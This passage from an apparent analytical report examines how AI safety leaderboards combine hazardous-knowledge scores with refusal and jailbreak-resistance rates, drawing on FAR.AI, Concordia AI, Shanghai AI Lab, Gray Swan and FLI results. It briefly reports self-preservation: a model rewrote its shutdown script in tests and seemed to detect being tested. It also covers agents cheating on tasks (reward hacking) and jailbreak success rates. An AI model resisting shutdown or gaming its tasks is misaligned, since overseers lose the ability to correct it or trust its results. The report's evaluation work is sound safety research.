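Asking an open-weight model questions may not reveal all of its dangerous knowledge either. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes work on models trained on DNA and protein sequences, such as Evo 2. Even after developers filtered dangerous pathogens out of the training data, harmful knowledge could persist in the models' internal layers, and common techniques could recover it. The result may not carry over to chatbots, since these models are specialized, but it is another reason to try retraining a model before trusting a low knowledge score.

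Open models also weaken the case for scoring only safeguards on closed models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous requests. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that strong safeguards on hosted models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are free to download. A hosted model's refusal rate can still be correct as a description of that model, but an attacker it refuses may get the answer from another.

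The usual reply is that this exposure belongs in a separate assessment. An index of hosted safeguards can rank services, while another measure covers what would happen if someone obtained the weights. Some organizations already divide the work this way. SecureBio publishes its refusal results in one tracker and its biosecurity capability scores, including VCT, on a separate dashboard. The Future of Life Institute lists safety benchmarks and the protection of weights as separate indicators, and its expert reviewers decide how much each counts toward a company's grade.

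Scoring only safeguards works for an index that states its scope, for example "safeguards of hosted models, tested in July 2026". A business choosing a service can use such a ranking without knowing how much virology each model has learned. The approach works less well when one table headed "safety" ranks closed and downloadable models together. Readers may take a high rank to mean a model is safe to release, which refusal rates cannot establish. The maker of such a table could rank only hosted services, or mark every model whose weights are public and link to an assessment of what it can do without its safeguards.

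## The case for combining dangerous knowledge with safeguards

Inverting a hazard-knowledge score penalizes a model for knowledge that its safeguards keep from attackers. Leaving the score out ignores how much an attacker gains when those safeguards fail. Combining the score with a measure of safeguards is meant to avoid both problems.

The simplest way to combine dangerous knowledge with safeguards is the product used earlier, h(1 − p), where h is accuracy on hazardous questions and p is the refusal rate. In an average, raising the refusal rate by ten percentage points changes every model's score by the same amount. In the product, it reduces risk more for models with more hazardous knowledge, by 0.085 when h is 0.85 but by 0.03 when h is 0.30.

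Developers already reason this way. In 2025, three leading companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The companies' case for safety now depended on the safeguards holding, a change described in the title of one analysis, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveys the thresholds that developers use to keep such risks at an acceptable level in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). In November 2026 it proposed rating jailbreaks partly by how much capability they give an attacker (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

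A knowledge score can mislead on its own. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Chinese AI safety organization Concordia AI, covers the August version of an open-weight Chinese model. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas tested, so an inverted index would have favored it over them. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Concordia AI concluded that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky to deploy. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation but could not change the findings.

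Suppose a model has a safety score of 90 in ordinary use and 50 under attack. If the score is a refusal rate, the share of requests that get through rises from 10% to 50%, so the product rises fivefold. An equally weighted average of p and 1 − h would fall by only 20 points out of 100.

### FAR.AI's case study

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, who work with the research organization FAR.AI, measured knowledge and refusals on the same material in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They wanted companies to test each model before adding safeguards, to see what it can do, and again afterward, to see whether the safeguards work.

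They used WMDP's chemistry questions to estimate how much each model would know without safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and recorded how often each model complied. The last column of the table is the knowledge estimate multiplied by the compliance rate.

| Model | Accuracy on WMDP chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests | Product |
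|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 0.35–0.375 |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% | below 0.113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% | below 0.083 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% | below 0.068 |

To turn the results into advice, the researchers set thresholds of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both, which they considered a serious safety concern requiring stronger safeguards. OpenAI's o1 was as accurate as GPT-4o but rarely complied, so it appeared safe to offer through a controlled API as long as nobody stole its weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate and also rarely complied, so they might be safe even with broader access.

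Either test alone would have missed one of these differences. The knowledge test did not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and o1 scored in the same range on the compliance test as the two models with lower knowledge scores.

The study is better evidence for measuring both dangerous knowledge and safeguards than for multiplying the two scores. GPT-4o comes last whether an equally weighted index adds the knowledge score, omits it or inverts it. Multiplication changes the size of the gap. GPT-4o's product is at least three times as high as any other model's, but if the index adds the two scores, GPT-4o could be as little as 0.025 behind Gemini 1.5 Pro.

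Bowen and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and the thresholds as arbitrary. The compliance threshold could be anywhere between 15% and 50% without changing the results, but an accuracy threshold of 50% would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the same category as o1.

All four models are now old. Gray Swan's tracker has newer results for 54 models, from a different test that uses jailbreaks. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. If the two models had equal chemical knowledge, multiplying knowledge by this chance would make Gemini 4 Neon about four times as risky. Averaging protection with inverted knowledge would put their scores only about two points apart.

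### What the product assumes about refusals

Multiplying h by 1 − p gives the share of dangerous requests that a model would answer correctly, but only if its refusals are unrelated to its knowledge. In practice, a model might refuse mainly when it knows the answer, which would make it safer than the product suggests, or comply mainly when it knows the answer, which would make it less safe.

The study matched its questions to its requests, which limits how much the relationship between a model's refusals and its knowledge could matter. Suppose each request corresponds to one question. GPT-4o knew the answers to at least 70% of the questions and complied with 50% of the requests, so for at least 20% of the requests it must have both known the answer and complied. For the other three models, this overlap can't exceed their compliance rates, which were below 15%. GPT-4o would therefore give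 the most correct answers to dangerous requests, whatever that relationship was.

Guessing weakens this result. After correcting for it, GPT-4o could answer between 60% and 67% of the questions without guessing, so the guaranteed overlap falls to about 10%, which another model could exceed. Testers could remove the uncertainty by grading whether each response is both compliant and correct, much as *SciHazard* does.

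The data can also be hard to get. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published by mid-2025 and found that OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but not for the models with their safeguards. Google's Gemini 1.5 model card reported results only with safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. An index maker relying on these documents could have calculated the product only for o1. The researchers recommended that companies report both kinds of test and give government AI security institutes access to models without safeguards.

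Reporting both also helps with a weakness of the product, which gives a model that knows little a low risk score even if it would answer anything. That score may be correct today, but it hides the developer's lack of working safeguards for a more knowledgeable successor.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a public index based on the same idea. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracked cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, meaning AI systems acting outside human control. The platform gives each model a Capability Score for what it could do, a Safety Score for how it behaves, and a Risk Index.

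The capability tests include WMDP's cybersecurity and chemistry questions. Others measure whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, solve hacking challenges (CyBench), troubleshoot laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench), plan cloning experiments or interpret DNA and protein sequences (two parts of LAB-Bench). The safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful biology and chemistry requests (SciKnowEval and SOSBench) and resists 31 jailbreak methods (StrongReject). They also include MASK, the test of lying under pressure, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

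The Risk Index counts WMDP as a dangerous capability, which is the right direction for an index of misuse risk. Its exact formula is unconfirmed, and a simple product is only one possibility.

Over the year before the first report, the cumulative maximum of the Risk Index rose in every domain:

- 31% in cyber offense
- 38% in biological risks
- 17% in chemical risks
- 50% in loss of control

The cumulative maximum is the highest index that any model has reached so far. A single model can raise it, and it never falls, even if every developer later improves its safeguards. These figures therefore show that the riskiest models became riskier, but not that typical models did.

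OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains, although they were among the most capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed experts on the cloning questions, and GPT-5 scored 71.5 on the DNA and protein questions, against 79 for humans. An index that only inverted such scores would have penalized both models heavily. They did better on the Risk Index because of their safeguards. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on jailbreak resistance.

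Other developers had less stable results. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in cyber offense, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan models became sharply riskier in biology, and xAI's Grok models in loss of control.

The report also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had much higher Capability Scores than other models but about the same Safety Scores. If knowledge and safeguards interact, a more capable model needs stronger safeguards to be equally safe. A model whose hazard-knowledge score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 has to halve the share of dangerous requests it answers to keep the product of the two the same.

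### Comparing models without a formula

The platform also identifies what it calls a risk Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Being on the frontier is a bad sign. Most of the models on it in 2025 were reasoning models.

In FAR.AI's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would be off the frontier, because GPT-4o scored higher on knowledge than either and complied more often. This comparison uses no weights, and the result is the same whether the knowledge scale starts at zero or at the chance floor.

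The drawback is that many pairs of models remain unranked. The invented models A, B and C are all on the frontier because, in each pair, the model that has more dangerous knowledge also refuses more. The platform still needs the Risk Index to compare models like these.

The frontier provides a useful test for sign errors. If one model knows more about weapons and also refuses fewer harmful requests, no index of misuse risk should rank it as safer. Omitting, inverting and multiplying the knowledge score all pass this test, but adding it can fail. Suppose one model has an h of 0.85 and a p of 0.70, and another has an h of 0.45 and a p of 0.80. The first is worse on both, but averaging the scores gives it 0.775, against 0.625 for the second.

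### The 2026 editions

The platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 came out on May 29. It found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. A single safety total could have hidden this difference.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, and announced in August that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. It is not clear how much of the rise comes from the models and how much from changes to the platform, which could include new tests and a new formula.

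The 2025 results suggest that more capable models alone could not easily have caused such a rise under the old tests, at least if the index was proportional to capability. The top score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was already 88.0, so a perfect score would have been only 14% higher. CyBench's top score was 40.0, so it could have risen by a factor of 2.5. Worse safeguards could also have raised the index severalfold, but the May report had just found that safeguards against misuse were improving.

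Harder safety tests are another possible explanation. In the DeepSeek evaluation, adaptive attacks lowered safety scores so much that adding such attacks to an index could multiply its risk figures even if the models stayed the same. A formula whose result jumps when a model crosses a threshold could have a similar effect.

Testing an old model with the new version would separate the two causes. Let V₁ and V₂ be the index under the old and new versions. Then

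V₂(new model) / V₁(old model) = [V₂(old model) / V₁(old model)] × [V₂(new model) / V₂(old model)]

The first factor on the right measures the change in the platform, and the second measures the change in the models. If an index rose fourfold and the old model's index doubled under the new version, the platform and the models would each account for a factor of two. Until such a comparison is available, readers cannot conclude from the announcement that AI became several times more dangerous between the two versions.

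### Attackers who keep trying

The simple product describes a single request. An attacker who fails once can try again, and the benefit of safeguards shrinks with each attempt. If attempts are independent and each has a probability p of being blocked, the risk after n attempts is

h(1 − pⁿ)

With one attempt, this is the ordinary product. As n grows, pⁿ approaches zero and the risk approaches h, so the models rank as they would if the index only inverted their knowledge scores.

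Repeated jailbreak attempts can quickly reduce the protection safeguards provide, as the two models from Gray Swan's tracker show. The table gives the chance of at least one successful jailbreak for chemical weapons, if attempts are independent.

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 13% | 44% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% | 1.3 |

After 100 attempts, a difference in the models' chemical knowledge could easily matter more than the difference between their safeguards. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

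The number of attempts an attacker makes can also change the ranking. Among the invented models, A is the safest for up to three attempts because it is good at refusing. C is the safest for four to ten. With eleven or more, A is the most dangerous of the three, and the order is the same as for plain inversion. The choice between inverting a score and combining it with safeguards therefore depends partly on how persistent an attacker is expected to be.

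Theft can be added in the same way. If t is the chance that an attacker gets a copy without safeguards, the risk from a single attempt becomes

h[t + (1 − t)(1 − p)]

For a model with a failure rate of 1.4%, a 1.4% chance of theft would almost double the risk. When a model's refusals are very good, the developer's security therefore matters as much as the refusals do. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* found Google DeepMind's account of its security believable, but found that level of security too low to prevent misuse of the models the company had at the time. For an open-weight model, t is 1 and the formula reduces to h.

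No public source gives reliable values of t for closed models, so an index maker who included t would have to guess its value. Leaving t out is also a guess, because it has the same effect as setting t to zero.

### Where each scale starts

Multiplying two scores makes sense only if zero on each scale means none of the thing being measured. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because 0 degrees does not mean an absence of heat.

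The top score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in the year before the platform's first report. That is a rise of 28% measured from zero, or 44% measured from the chance floor of 25. Percentage rises in a Risk Index also depend on the choice of zero point, so a 31% rise in cyber risk has a clear meaning only if the formula has a meaningful zero.

Rankings depend on it too. If c is the accuracy that counts as zero knowledge, the product becomes (h − c)(1 − p). Two models i and j then tie when

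c = [hᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − hⱼ(1 − pⱼ)] / (pⱼ − pᵢ)

For the invented models A and C, this gives 0.117, so A is safer if the zero is below 11.7% accuracy and C is safer if it is above.

The chance floor is the natural zero for a multiple-choice test but may be too low a zero for danger, because a model that does slightly better than guessing may give an attacker nothing that a web search would not. An index maker could start the scale at the accuracy of a non-expert with internet access, or at that of an expert. Using FAR.AI's illustrative threshold of 60% as the zero would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a risk score of zero, even if they complied with every dangerous request. Raising the zero makes the index depend more on the assumption that knowledge below that point is harmless.

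At the other end of the safeguard scale, a model that refused all 398 of BioTIER's hazardous requests would have a p of 1, and its calculated risk would be zero however much it knew. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.75% would still have a 5% chance of refusing all 398. Using 0.75% as the failure rate instead of zero would be more cautious and would let the knowledge score still affect the result, but it would not account for jailbreaks, which BioTIER doesn't test.

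Some safety scores measure more than how often a model's safeguards fail. A model that scores 80 out of 100 on a jailbreak test does not necessarily give in to 20% of attacks, because the tester may also have graded how useful its answers were. Subtracting the score from 100 would still rank models correctly, but the result would not be a probability, and multiplying it by a dangerous-knowledge score would give a number with no clear unit.

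### Whether the safeguards cover the dangerous knowledge

FAR.AI built its requests from the same questions it used to test knowledge. Most indices take the knowledge and refusal scores from separate benchmarks, and the result can depend heavily on which refusal test they use. In the platform's 2025 report, 40% of models refused more than 80% of harmful biology requests on SciKnowEval, but only 15% did so on SOSBench. If a model refused 80% of requests on one test and 20% on the other, its product would be four times as high with the second test, even though its knowledge was the same.

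Averaging over subjects before multiplying can also hide whether a model complies in the subject it knows better. Suppose a model scores 90% on chemistry knowledge and 30% on biology, and answers 80% of dangerous requests in one subject and none in the other. Its average knowledge is 0.60 and its average compliance is 0.40, so the product is 0.24. Multiplying within each subject and then averaging gives 0.36 if the model complies in chemistry and 0.12 if it complies in biology. An index should therefore multiply before averaging. The platform partly avoids the problem by reporting each domain separately.

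The product can count refusals twice in a model's favor if the tester marks them as wrong answers, as can an average that includes an inverted knowledge score. A model that knows 90% of the answers and lets through 10% of dangerous requests should have a risk score of 0.09. If refusals cut its measured knowledge to 30%, the score falls to 0.03. Concordia AI checked the logs for refusals on capability tasks in its DeepSeek evaluation, a sensible precaution for any index of this kind.

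The value of p also depends on how people use the model. When Concordia AI added external guardrails to DeepSeek V4 Pro, its safety scores under attack improved by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would resist being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The evaluators advised caution about the shutdown results because the model often seemed to recognize it was being tested.

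An index should therefore give an open-weight model like this one two risk figures, one with guardrails and one without.

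## The case for reporting hazard scores separately

Even if an index gives every score the correct sign, good scores on some tests can cancel a dangerous score on another. In an average of ten equally weighted safety tests, a 45-point fall in a model's resistance to requests for biological weapons would be offset by a five-point gain on each of the other nine tests, which might cover flattery or social bias.

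People who favor reporting hazard scores separately object to letting good results on other safety measures offset a poor hazard score. Those results do nothing to stop an attacker who has obtained a working protocol, so they think a hazard score should be able to trigger a decision by itself.

Many decisions already depend on results for a single hazard. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that developers use biology results to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their release plans. The Future of Life Institute gives two recent examples. Meta concluded that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology, but rated its cyber risk as moderate. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not for chemical,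 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither company could have used an average of the two areas to work out which safeguards it needed.

The tests also measure different things. A working group that NTI runs with Concordia AI distinguishes tests of a model's capability, tests of its safeguards, and tests of how much AI improves human performance. NTI (2026) states that none of them directly measures biological risk, which is a reason to be wary of any total that combines them.

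### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones separately for each type of risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable outcome. Developers can deploy a green-zone model routinely while monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red-zone model calls for suspending development, deployment or both.

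The lab tested 18 models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. It found that none had crossed a red line. In biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone.

Because each area has its own lines, a model cannot make up for dangerous biology results by being less manipulative. Within biology and chemistry, however, the lab does average knowledge with safeguards. Its biology safety score is

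S = [(1 − W) + (1 − T) + R₁ + R₂] / 4

where W is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, T is accuracy at predicting whether proteins are toxic, and R₁ and R₂ are refusal rates on SciKnowEval and SOSBench. To set the yellow line, the lab put in a human-expert score of 60.5% for W, a provisional expert level of 80% for T, and 80% for each refusal rate. The result is 54.9%, which it rounds to 55%.

The table applies the formula to some of the lab's published results. A safety score below 55% puts a model in the yellow zone.

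| Model | WMDP biology | Toxicity prediction | SciKnowEval refusals | SOSBench refusals | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 48.0% | 100% | 74.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 83.0% | 72.2% | 93.6% | 87.7% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 87.1% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 95.6% | 52.9% |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 91.0% | 100% | 74.8% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 83.4% | 86.4% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 21.2% |

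The lab ran three of its models both with and without reasoning, so it has 21 sets of results. Only the first two in the table score above 55%. Llama 3.1 8B is one of them. It outscores the experts on WMDP and refuses fewer than 80% of SOSBench prompts, but its weak toxicity predictions and perfect SciKnowEval score more than make up for both.

A rule that assessed knowledge and safeguards separately would classify two models differently. Suppose a model enters the yellow zone if it both beats the experts on WMDP and refuses less than 80% of requests on either refusal test. Every model beats the experts, so the zone would depend only on refusal rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning would leave the yellow zone, Llama 3.1 8B would enter it, and Claude Sonnet 4 would stay out of it. The other 18 results would remain yellow.

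The lab also plots average hazardous knowledge against average refusals without combining them. The chart shows similar knowledge scores for o4-mini and Qwen3 32B (89% and 85%) but very different refusal scores (87% and 27%), so readers can see which model needs better safeguards.

Chemistry has its own threshold, 51.3%. By the lab's formula, o4-mini scores 51.1%, and only Llama 3.1 8B exceeds the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning refused 93.9% of SOSBench's chemistry requests but only 29.5% of SciKnowEval's, and its average of 48.4% hides this gap.

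Averaging capability scores can also hide a warning. On a test of finding errors in biology protocols, o4-mini scored 45.1%, against 38.4% for human experts. On a second troubleshooting test, it scored 64.8%, against 79.0% for experts. The lab averages the error rates from the two tests, so o4-mini does not reach the warning threshold for troubleshooting. If each test had its own threshold, o4-mini would have triggered a warning on the first.

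Thresholds need a clear direction as much as averages do. The lab scores both cyber and biology so that higher is safer. It reports that all models "surpass" the cyber safety thresholds, meaning they are on the safe side, but that most models "exceed" the biology threshold, meaning they are on the dangerous side.

A later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It updates five risk areas but not biology or chemistry, so the results above still date from July 2025.

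### An index named for what it measures

SecureBio avoids the problem of direction by presenting its total as a capability score rather than a safety score. Its dashboard of biology results, which covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures, includes a Bio Capabilities Index, on which a higher value means a more capable model.

The index uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes it, explains that most benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models within one to three years, so it stitches many of them together. The method applies the item response formula, described earlier for single WMDP questions, to whole benchmarks:

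expected score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a, as before, is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The method estimates all three from the whole table of results. If enough models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, it can compare a model tested only on the old one with a model tested only on the new one.

Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini a single rating of about 142, although the model scored 78% on practice problems for a mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test. The rating method attributes much of that gap to the difference in difficulty. GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath and has a rating of about 139.

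The Bio Capabilities Index has no sign error under the test used throughout this report. If a model's virology score rises and nothing else changes, its index should rise too, as the name implies. If the same numbers were published as a "biosecurity index" with the highest score at the top, the name would imply that the most capable models were the safest.

The index's scale also has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. To turn the index into a measure of risk, an analyst would have to choose a zero before multiplying a rating by the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

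The index's name also does not determine what it should cover. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes the SecureBio team's main goal as measuring capabilities relevant to biosecurity. Many of those capabilities also help ordinary researchers, so a rise in the index is a reason to check safeguards but does not show how much the danger has grown.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

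Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its front page labels the results "lower is better" and gives no overall score.

The labels matter because the benchmark names could mislead. Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7% on "Chemical Misuse Safeguards", which is the chance that an attempt to break its safeguards succeeds. Without the label, a reader might think the safeguards worked 5.7% of the time. The page's heading is also confusing because it refers to tests for "harmful capabilities", although the chemical and biological benchmarks measure safeguards, not knowledge.

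An overall score would also be hard to calculate fairly, because Gray Swan has not run every test on every model. It has results for 54 models on each of the two weapons benchmarks, but for only 20 on reward hacking, its test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. An average of the available results would partly reflect which tests Gray Swan had run on each model.

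Some comparisons don't need a composite score. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6.2 Sol on chemical safeguards, biological safeguards and reward hacking, and Sol did better than Gemini 4 Neon on all three. Any average of these results would rank the models in the same order, as long as it treated a lower rate on each test as better.

### What the Future of Life Institute grades

The AI Safety Index grades companies, so the question of how to count a hazard score mostly doesn't arise. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. In the risk assessment domain, they looked at whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to bring out a model's full abilities, and whether outsiders check the work.

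A worrying test result therefore does not automatically lower a company's grade. The Future of Life Institute places OpenAI first in risk assessment, with a C+, although OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as highly capable in both biology and cyberattacks. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai, which have published little or nothing about such tests, received an F. This way of grading gives companies a reason to look for dangerous capabilities and report them, unlike an index that simply inverts the scores.

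The grading scale does take some account of the test results. An A requires "no serious harm potential" as well as excellent testing, and the descriptions of lower grades refer to how well the company controls serious harms. A strict reviewer could therefore mark down a company that tested thoroughly and found a serious danger.

Model scores enter through a different domain, current harms, which draws on four outside sources:

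| Source | What it measures | Safer direction |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Responses to harmful requests, and social bias | Higher |
| AIR-Bench | Refusals across 314 kinds of risk | Higher |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness | Higher |
| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | Misuse, calibration, honesty and harmful behavior | Lower |

None of the four directly measures how much a model knows about weapons. The institute presents each in its own table and lets the reviewers weigh them, so no formula can combine them with the wrong sign. A reviewer could still misread a table, especially the Risk Index's mislabeled virology figures.

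The overall grade does let a strong domain make up for a weak one, because it averages all six. Anthropic has a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI, and a B+ for sharing information. Its overall grade is a C+. If each company's overall grade were capped at its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. That rule would stop good disclosure from making up for a weak safety plan. It would also give the same grade to Meta, which currently averages 1.32 out of 4.3, and Mistral, which averages 0.33.

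### Readers will rank the models anyway

Critics reply that readers want to know which model is safest, and that journalists will name one even if a tracker doesn't publish a total. Withholding the total would then leave the choice of weights to people who know less about the tests.

Some coverage of Gray Swan's tracker supports the case for separate scores. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) presents the tracker as a general comparison of safety, with a headline that describes open models as "faring worst". On reward hacking, at least, the two worst results came from closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

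Other journalists were more precise. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that the tracker ranks models by how often their agents cheat. Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also refers to cheating, though it suggests wider implications. Both articles rank models or companies, but on something Gray Swan measured.

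Publishing a total score encourages broader claims about a company's safety. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's index as a safety ranking with Anthropic at the top. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasts that ranking with a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system.

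The institute's reviewers criticized the company's military work. But military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so if the weights were equal, it would count for less than 2% of the overall grade. Readers who see only the grade cannot tell that the reviewers raised the issue.

These few articles suggest that leaving out the total can affect coverage, though they cannot show that separate reporting generally leads to better journalism. When a tracker publishes only separate results, a journalist who wants a single winner has to pick a test or invent a formula, and readers can question that choice.

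Supporters of separate reporting can also make misuse of their data less likely. A tracker could let users sort by one hazard at a time and repeat in every downloaded file whether higher scores are better or worse. It could also show where one model is worse than another on every relevant test, which would answer some requests for a ranking without weighting the tests.

### Thresholds are value judgments too

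Using hazard scores to trigger decisions requires someone to set thresholds. Small changes to Shanghai AI Lab's figures would move models between zones. Requiring a 90% refusal rate in biology instead of 80% would raise the yellow line to 59.9% and put Claude Sonnet 4 in the yellow zone. Requiring 70% would lower the line to 49.9% and take Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning out of it. Shanghai AI Lab describes the lines as preliminary and calls for a detailed study of possible attacks before anyone sets firm ones.

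Company thresholds are often harder to examine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that developers often don't state in their safety frameworks why they chose a threshold or how a test result relates to the severity or likelihood of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored such frameworks against risk-management practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do. Numerical limits are also uncommon. METR, which tests AI models, names only xAI and Magic in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

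Supporters of separate reporting can accept all this and point out that an average also contains value judgments. Its weights determine how much extra help with a pathogen is acceptable in return for less flattery. A biosecurity expert can argue about whether an 80% refusal rate is enough, but would find it much harder to judge whether biology should have a weight of 0.1.

A sharp line also exaggerates small differences. In chemistry, o4-mini missed the yellow line by about 0.3 points, which is less than the chance variation from WMDP's 408 chemistry questions alone. The lab could publish a margin of error and treat models close to the line as uncertain. Publishing the unrounded score beside the zone would also let readers set their own line.

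Thresholds eventually stop being useful. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, even Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, scored 73.5% on WMDP biology, beating the experts. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many dual-use biology tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks. A new model would still cross a WMDP warning threshold, but that would reveal little about what it can do that earlier models could not.

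The Frontier Model Forum compares fixed baselines with moving baselines, which account for the risks other models already pose. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a cautious developer while less careful competitors carry on. A moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", where each new model may add only a little risk but the total keeps growing. The industry has not settled on which to use.

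The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain risk thresholds, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If a company moves its threshold, outsiders can use a published hazard score to check whether the model would have crossed the old one, although the score cannot force the company to keep its promise.

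## How far published rankings depend on the convention

Whether an index adds, omits, inverts or combines hazard scores matters to a leaderboard's readers only if the choice changes the order of real models. Checking this requires hazard-knowledge and protective scores for the same models under the same conditions, which few sources provide. Marshall and colleagues measured refusals in 52 models but not what the models know. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives both kinds of score, about 54% on VCT and a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk prompts, but for only one model.

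The best match is the set of biology tests Shanghai AI Lab ran in 2025. All 21 sets of results come from the same testing software and cover WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, 297 openly harmful questions from SciKnowEval and 600 subtler requests from SOSBench. The models are now old, so the results can show how the conventions affect rankings but not which current model is safest. SecureBio's dashboard, which runs knowledge and refusal tests through one pipeline, would be a natural source for repeating the exercise with newer models.

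### Re-ranking 21 sets of results

In the table, h is WMDP accuracy and p is the average of the two refusal rates. The three tests have equal weight, so adding h gives (2p + h)/3 and inverting it gives (2p + 1 − h)/3. Multiplying gives h(1 − p), where lower is safer. The last four columns are ranks, with 1 the safest. These ranks are this report's calculations from Shanghai AI Lab's scores, not the lab's own results.

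| Model | h | p | Add | Omit | Invert | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
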